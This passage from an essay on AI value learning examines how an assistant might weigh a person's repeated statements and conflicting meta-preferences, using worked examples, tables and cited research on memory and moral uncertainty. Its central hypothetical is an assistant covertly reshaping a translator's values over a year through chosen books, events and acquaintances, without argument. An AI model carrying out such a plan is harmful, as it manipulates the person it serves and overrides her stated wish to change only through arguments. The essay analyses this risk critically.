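Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. A realistic account of the man has to describe both his tastes and his biases, such as ordering whatever the waiter mentioned last. An account in which he wants exactly what he does is simpler. An account in which he has the opposite tastes and always acts against them is about as simple as the realistic one, since it only reverses two signs. This part of the argument depends on how one measures simplicity, and they acknowledge that it fails for some contrived measures.

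Text has the same problem, because how readily a person speaks is part of the planner. So the sales manager and her colleague could produce identical word counts even though they weight their values differently.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can infer each other's preferences despite this result because they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, because observation can't supply them. If the nurse has weeks to think, understands both offers and turns down £8,000, most people would assume that she wanted the Saturdays more than the money. This assumption is much safer than the one behind the frequency proxy, and a learner that adopts it can reject the theory that she secretly hates Saturdays.

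The same assumption could still mislead a learner about the man who leases a car to impress his neighbours. He also had weeks to think, but he wishes he cared less about what they see. Whether his choice counts as a preference or a mistake depends partly on whether the learner accepts his own judgement or an observer's.

### Correcting too much

Each of these methods can also discard real evidence. Say the man who has argued about animal welfare for ten years has raised it himself on a hundred separate occasions. If a learner treats his statements as near-copies, with a correlation r of 0.8, they count as about 1.2 independent statements. If the true correlation is 0.1, they should count as about 9, so the learner would discard most of the evidence from ten years of voluntary effort.

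Dividing by opportunities has a similar drawback when people create their own opportunities, as the hospice nurse did by choosing his job. A speaker model built on the assumption that everyone seeks approval would also discount what a sincere person says if her friends happen to agree with her.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of trade-off in seven models with stored memories. With all memories in a plain list, information from an unrelated part of the user's life affected answers in 56.2% of the cases designed to test for it. A strict filter that passed on only memories closely matching the question cut this to 24.4%, but raised failures to use a helpful memory from 23.3% to 71.3%.

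Hannoon and colleagues found that a gentler method worked better overall. They kept every memory but sorted them under headings such as health, work and family, adding new headings where needed. Unwanted influence fell by 8.8 percentage points on average, and failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly, to 20.7%. The method did little to stop models from agreeing too readily with users' stored beliefs. The tests averaged at most 16 memories per question, far fewer than an assistant would collect in a few years.

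Designers can test how strongly to correct for frequency. They could collect messages from people who have made known sacrifices, try several values of r or several caps on the weights, and keep the setting that best predicts what other people gave up. Wojtowicz and colleagues did a version of this with choices. Their live experiment gave people's edits a fixed strength of 2.0. When they later tuned the strength on some participants and tested it on others, the best value for dilemmas was almost always between 0.01 and 1, so even corrections that came directly from the person had carried too much weight.

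## Weighing a person's rival views on how their values should change

The man who leases a car to impress his neighbours has a clear meta-preference to care less about status. A learner can respect it fairly easily because nothing else he has said opposes it. But people can hold conflicting views about how their values should change.

Consider a translator who grew up in a traditional family. Over ten years she has written "I want to become more open to change" 30 times, mostly in New Year messages and on dating apps. She has written "my values should change only through arguments I accept now" 3 times, all after her brother joined a religious sect that won him over with friendship and almost no argument. Her assistant could spend a year choosing books, events and acquaintances that would gradually loosen her attachment to tradition. The plan fits her wish for openness, but it would change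 her through company and habit, without arguments.

### How one wrong weight affects many values

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote a proof that behaviour alone can't settle what a person wants, proposed a way to combine a person's rival views on how their values should change in a 2019 research agenda. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that the AI first identifies the person's "partial preferences", each of which compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. The weight of a partial preference depends on how intensely the person holds it. The AI then groups similar partial preferences, extends them to situations the person hasn't considered, and adds them up by weight to get a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score.

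Meta-preferences raise or lower these weights. When meta-preferences conflict, the AI has to weigh them against each other too. A meta-preference doesn't automatically take priority just because it is more abstract, so a vague wish to live by a tidy moral rule need not override a strong love for one person.

Armstrong's earlier post *Resolving human values completely and adequately* gives a formula for the adjustment. In simplified form,

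final weight of v = own weight of v + Σ s(m,v) × W(m),

where W(m) is the weight of meta-preference m, and s(m,v) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far m favours or opposes value v. Negative totals become zero. Suppose the translator's wish for openness really has a weight of 20, but a learner gives it 60 because she repeats it so often.

| Value | Own weight | Support from the wish for openness | Final weight (wish at 20) | Final weight (wish at 60) |
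|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Tradition | 45 | −0.5 | 35 | 15 |
| Security | 40 | −0.5 | 30 | 10 |
| Curiosity | 30 | +0.5 | 40 | 60 |
| Adventure | 15 | +0.5 | 25 | 45 |

Curiosity now outranks family, and adventure outranks tradition and security, although the learner had estimated all five starting weights correctly. If it had instead misjudged the starting weight of adventure by 40, the other four weights would have stayed correct. If it had given the wish for openness a weight of 90, tradition would have fallen to zero and played no part in any later decision.

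In *A theory of human values* (2019), Armstrong's weights reflect "some measure of the intensity" of each preference, not how often the person mentions it. But a learner that has only the translator's messages can't observe intensity directly, and 30 messages about a wish can easily make it look intense.

Even an accurate measure of a view's weight might not be enough. Charlie Steiner, who is sympathetic to the agenda, writes in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* that "humans often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented". Steiner would trust an already questionable AI even less if it added more steps of this kind. Counting mentions would make the problem worse whenever people often voice a bad idea about how their values should change.

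In a discussion of *A theory of human values*, Wei Dai objected that many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that ordinary preferences should get more weight in those cases. That would limit the damage, but someone has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible. Armstrong also concedes that it is "somewhat arbitrary" how much weight a meta-preference needs before it seriously changes the method.

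### Why counts are weaker evidence for meta-preferences

No study seems to have measured how often people voice meta-preferences, or how well that frequency matches what they would endorse on reflection. The reasons for distrusting frequency here are therefore inferences, mostly from what happens with ordinary values.

People probably voice these views much less often than they mention money or family, and small counts depend heavily on chance. Suppose the translator voices her view about arguments three times a decade on average, on independent occasions. If she never changed her mind, she would still voice it once or not at all in about 20% of decades, and five times or more in about 18%. Her three actual mentions weren't even independent, since they all came from the same family crisis.

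People also have more occasions to voice some meta-preferences than others. They tend to discuss how they should change when they make resolutions, go through a crisis or have a philosophical conversation, and hardly anyone makes a New Year's resolution to keep the values they have. Every New Year gave the translator an occasion to say how she wanted to change, but she had little reason to object to being changed without argument until it happened to her brother.

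Expressing openness also makes a good impression. On a dating app, "I want to become more open to change" sounds attractive and commits her to nothing, while demanding arguments before she changes her values could sound stubborn.

Repeating a wish to change can even be evidence that the wish has little weight. If the translator says for the thirtieth time that she wants to be more open to change, she presumably hasn't changed as much as she hoped, either because she finds it difficult or because she wouldn't give up much to do it. Her wish also implies that she isn't very open to change now, but a program that counted words about novelty could misread it as a sign that she already values novelty.

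With ordinary values, a learner can check the counts against the sacrifices a person makes, as when the nurse turned down £8,000 to keep her Saturdays. Some meta-preferences also lead to sacrifices. A man who pays for three years of counselling to become less angry has shown that he gives this wish some weight. But few choices test a person's view about which influences should be allowed to change them, and the results of those choices may take years to appear.

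By then, the person judging the results may have different values. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limits on how AI systems may change people, including that the person should approve of what happened by the preferences they have at the end. After a year of new friends and books, the translator might well approve. But the plan would have passed the test partly by changing her values, which her demand for arguments she accepts *now* was meant to prevent. Kanwal and Tran also want protection against manipulation, which might rule the plan out.

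### Expected choiceworthiness

Suppose the plan is worth +1 according to her wish for openness and −4 according to her view about arguments, and that doing nothing is worth 0 on both. If the wish for openness has weight p and the view about arguments has weight 1 − p, the plan's expected value is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4.

The plan breaks even at p = 0.8.

| Basis for the weights | Weight of openness | Expected value of the plan |
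|---|---|---|
| Share of mentions | 10/11 (about 0.91) | +6/11 (about +0.55) |
| Break-even | 0.80 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | −1.5 |

A learner that counts mentions would go ahead, while one that weights the views equally would not. Even a small adjustment for repeated statements would reverse the decision of the learner that counts mentions. Under the formula for the effective number of statements, the weight of openness falls below 0.8 once the errors in any two mentions of the same view have a correlation above 0.0625.

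Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call this calculation maximising expected choiceworthiness. Philosophers developed it for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory scores every option for choiceworthiness, and the person averages the scores, weighting each by their credence, or degree of belief, in the theory. A learner could apply the method to the translator by treating p as the probability that she would side with openness if she thought the conflict through. Writing a sentence 30 times does not make that probability 10/11.

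The method at least lets high stakes make up for a low weight. Even with the weights based on mentions, the assistant would reject the plan if its value according to the view about arguments were below −10. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss a similar choice in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). One option is right according to a theory with 80% credence but a major wrong according to a theory with 20%. The other option is a minor wrong according to the more probable theory and right according to the less probable one. They don't say which option to choose, because the answer depends on how much worse the major wrong is than the minor one.

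A learner would have to estimate those stakes from her messages too. If she wrote after a visit to her brother that she would rather die than end up like him, the learner might change the −4 to −400. Her view about arguments could then block the plan even if the learner gave that view a weight of only about 0.25%. Newberry and Ord call this problem fanaticism: a theory with extreme stakes can dominate a decision even if the person hardly believes it. A learner that corrected for frequency could therefore still be misled by vivid writing.

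No widely accepted method puts the scores of different theories, or the translator's +1 and −4, on one scale. One option is to score the best outcome on each view as 1 and the worst as 0. The plan then scores p and doing nothing scores 1 − p, so the break-even point drops to 0.5. This removes the risk of fanaticism, but also the information that the plan is much worse on one view than it is good on the other. The count of 30 to 3 would then easily decide the matter.

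### A parliament of her own views

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates, and called the idea "a kind of metaphor". In the version Newberry and Ord prefer, each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, and may propose new options or trade votes on one issue for votes on another. Each then votes for one option. The delegates believe that a lottery will choose the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

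If each view gets delegates according to how often the translator mentions it, her parliament has ten for openness and one for the view about arguments. Suppose someone proposes a compromise in which the assistant explains the effect it expects from each book or event, gives its reasons, and lets her refuse. It is worth 0.7 to the openness delegates and 0 to the other delegate. Without a deal, the openness delegates expect a 10/11 chance of the full plan, worth about 0.91 to them, so they refuse and win the vote 10 to 1. If both views had the same number of delegates, the openness delegates would expect only 0.5 and accept the compromise.

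More generally, the openness delegates accept a compromise only if it is worth more than p to them. Wrong weights therefore affect both which compromises are possible and which side wins. If no compromise is available, the parliament approves the plan whenever openness has more than half the delegates. At p = 0.7, for example, it would approve the plan, while under expected choiceworthiness the plan would be worth −0.5 and be rejected.

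Changing −4 to −400 wouldn't give the view about arguments any more delegates, so a dramatic message can't control the parliament's decisions. But high stakes also do less to protect the translator from a bad count. The minority delegate can trade votes on minor matters for votes on important ones only if the parliament considers them together. In a debate on the whole year's plan, that delegate could accept fifty harmless novels in return for cancelling three weekends with a group that resembles the sect. If the assistant held a separate vote on each event, openness could win every time.

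Newberry and Ord acknowledge that voting on each decision separately can produce a series of decisions that is worse according to every theory than another series the person could have chosen. Considering all the decisions together solves this, but soon becomes too complicated to work out.

Kanwal and Tran avoid weighing meta-preferences in this way by treating them as limits on what a system may do. If a designer treated the translator's view about arguments as a limit, it would block the plan even if the translator had voiced that view only once. But the designer would first have to decide to treat this view, and not the translator's wish for openness, as a limit. Kanwal and Tran note that when a person's layers of preference conflict, it is unclear which should have authority.

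### Counting as a default

A designer might still prefer to count how often the translator voices each view, because counting relies on her own words and doesn't require anyone to judge which view is wiser. That judgment could easily reflect the values of whoever makes it. A designer who admires open-mindedness, for example, would have no trouble finding reasons to approve the plan.

The translator did write those words, but she never said that writing something ten times as often gives it ten times the weight. A learner can use her words without counting how often she repeats them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide people through a dialogue to work out and express their values. Such a dialogue could show the translator her two statements side by side and ask her about the plan. Her answer might depend on how the assistant phrased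 the question, but she would be addressing the actual conflict, which none of her 33 messages did.

Counting also requires more judgement about her than it seems to. The designer has to decide whether "I should try new things" expresses the same view as "I want to become more open to change", and whether to count mentions or words. Suppose the 30 mentions of openness contain 240 words, while the three messages about arguments, including a long email to her brother, contain 960. If the designer weights views by their share of words, openness gets a weight of 0.2 and the plan's expected value is −3.

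Equal weights aren't neutral either. If the learner treated openness to people and openness to ideas as separate views, three equal weights would give openness two-thirds of the total instead of half. Newberry and Ord describe a similar problem with following whichever moral theory a person finds most probable. Someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions, would follow egoism because each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%.

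The designer could also avoid the conflict by dropping the view that comes up less often. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong warns against making people's preferences consistent no matter what is lost, because very simple preferences are easy to make consistent and valuable ones can disappear along the way. The translator's demand for arguments may be her main protection against the kind of change that happened to her brother.

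Her messages could therefore support a weight for openness anywhere from 0.2 to 0.91, depending on how the learner counts, and the plan is worthwhile only if the weight is above 0.8. The assistant should ask her before starting, because asking would take a few minutes and a year of new habits and friends could be hard to undo.

### Whether repetition should count

Asking a person may reveal that she also has views on how to interpret what she says. She might think that if she keeps saying something, she means it, but also that nobody should hold her to the New Year's resolutions she repeats every January. These views disagree about whether repetition should count, so a learner that weighs them by repetition assumes that it should. If the learner uses another rule, she may have views about that rule too, and so on without end.

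In Armstrong's approach, the designer chooses a starting method, which the person's views can then modify. *Resolving human values completely and adequately* also prevents a value from directly supporting itself. Armstrong doubts that many people have strong intuitions about the right method, and suspects that those who do mostly want to help a particular ordinary value. For example, the translator's only reason for insisting that repetition counts might be that a date has just questioned how open she really is.

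Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, argues that designers who try to avoid arbitrary choices face a similar regress, and that existing proposals for where to stop are either too arbitrary or too hard to put into practice.

In some cases, the regress settles on an answer. Suppose the translator has written "if I keep saying something, I mean it" four times and "don't hold me to what I say every January" once. The learner mixes two rules, counting mentions and giving every view equal weight. Let c be the share it gives to counting. By mentions, the view that repetition counts has a weight of 0.8, and by equal weights it has 0.5. If the learner uses the mixture to weigh her views about repetition, the new share is

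0.8 × c + 0.5 × (1 − c).

If it starts with c = 0, it gets 0.5, then 0.65, then about 0.70. If it starts with c = 1, it gets 0.8, then 0.74, then about 0.72. Both series approach 5/7, or about 0.71, so the starting point makes no difference. But a designer chose the two rules and how to mix them, and a different choice could lead to a different answer.

With c = 5/7, the wish for openness gets a weight of about 0.792 and the plan's expected value is about −0.04, so the assistant would narrowly reject it. If she had written "if I keep saying something, I mean it" once more, c would settle at 0.75, the weight on openness would be about 0.807, and the assistant would go ahead.
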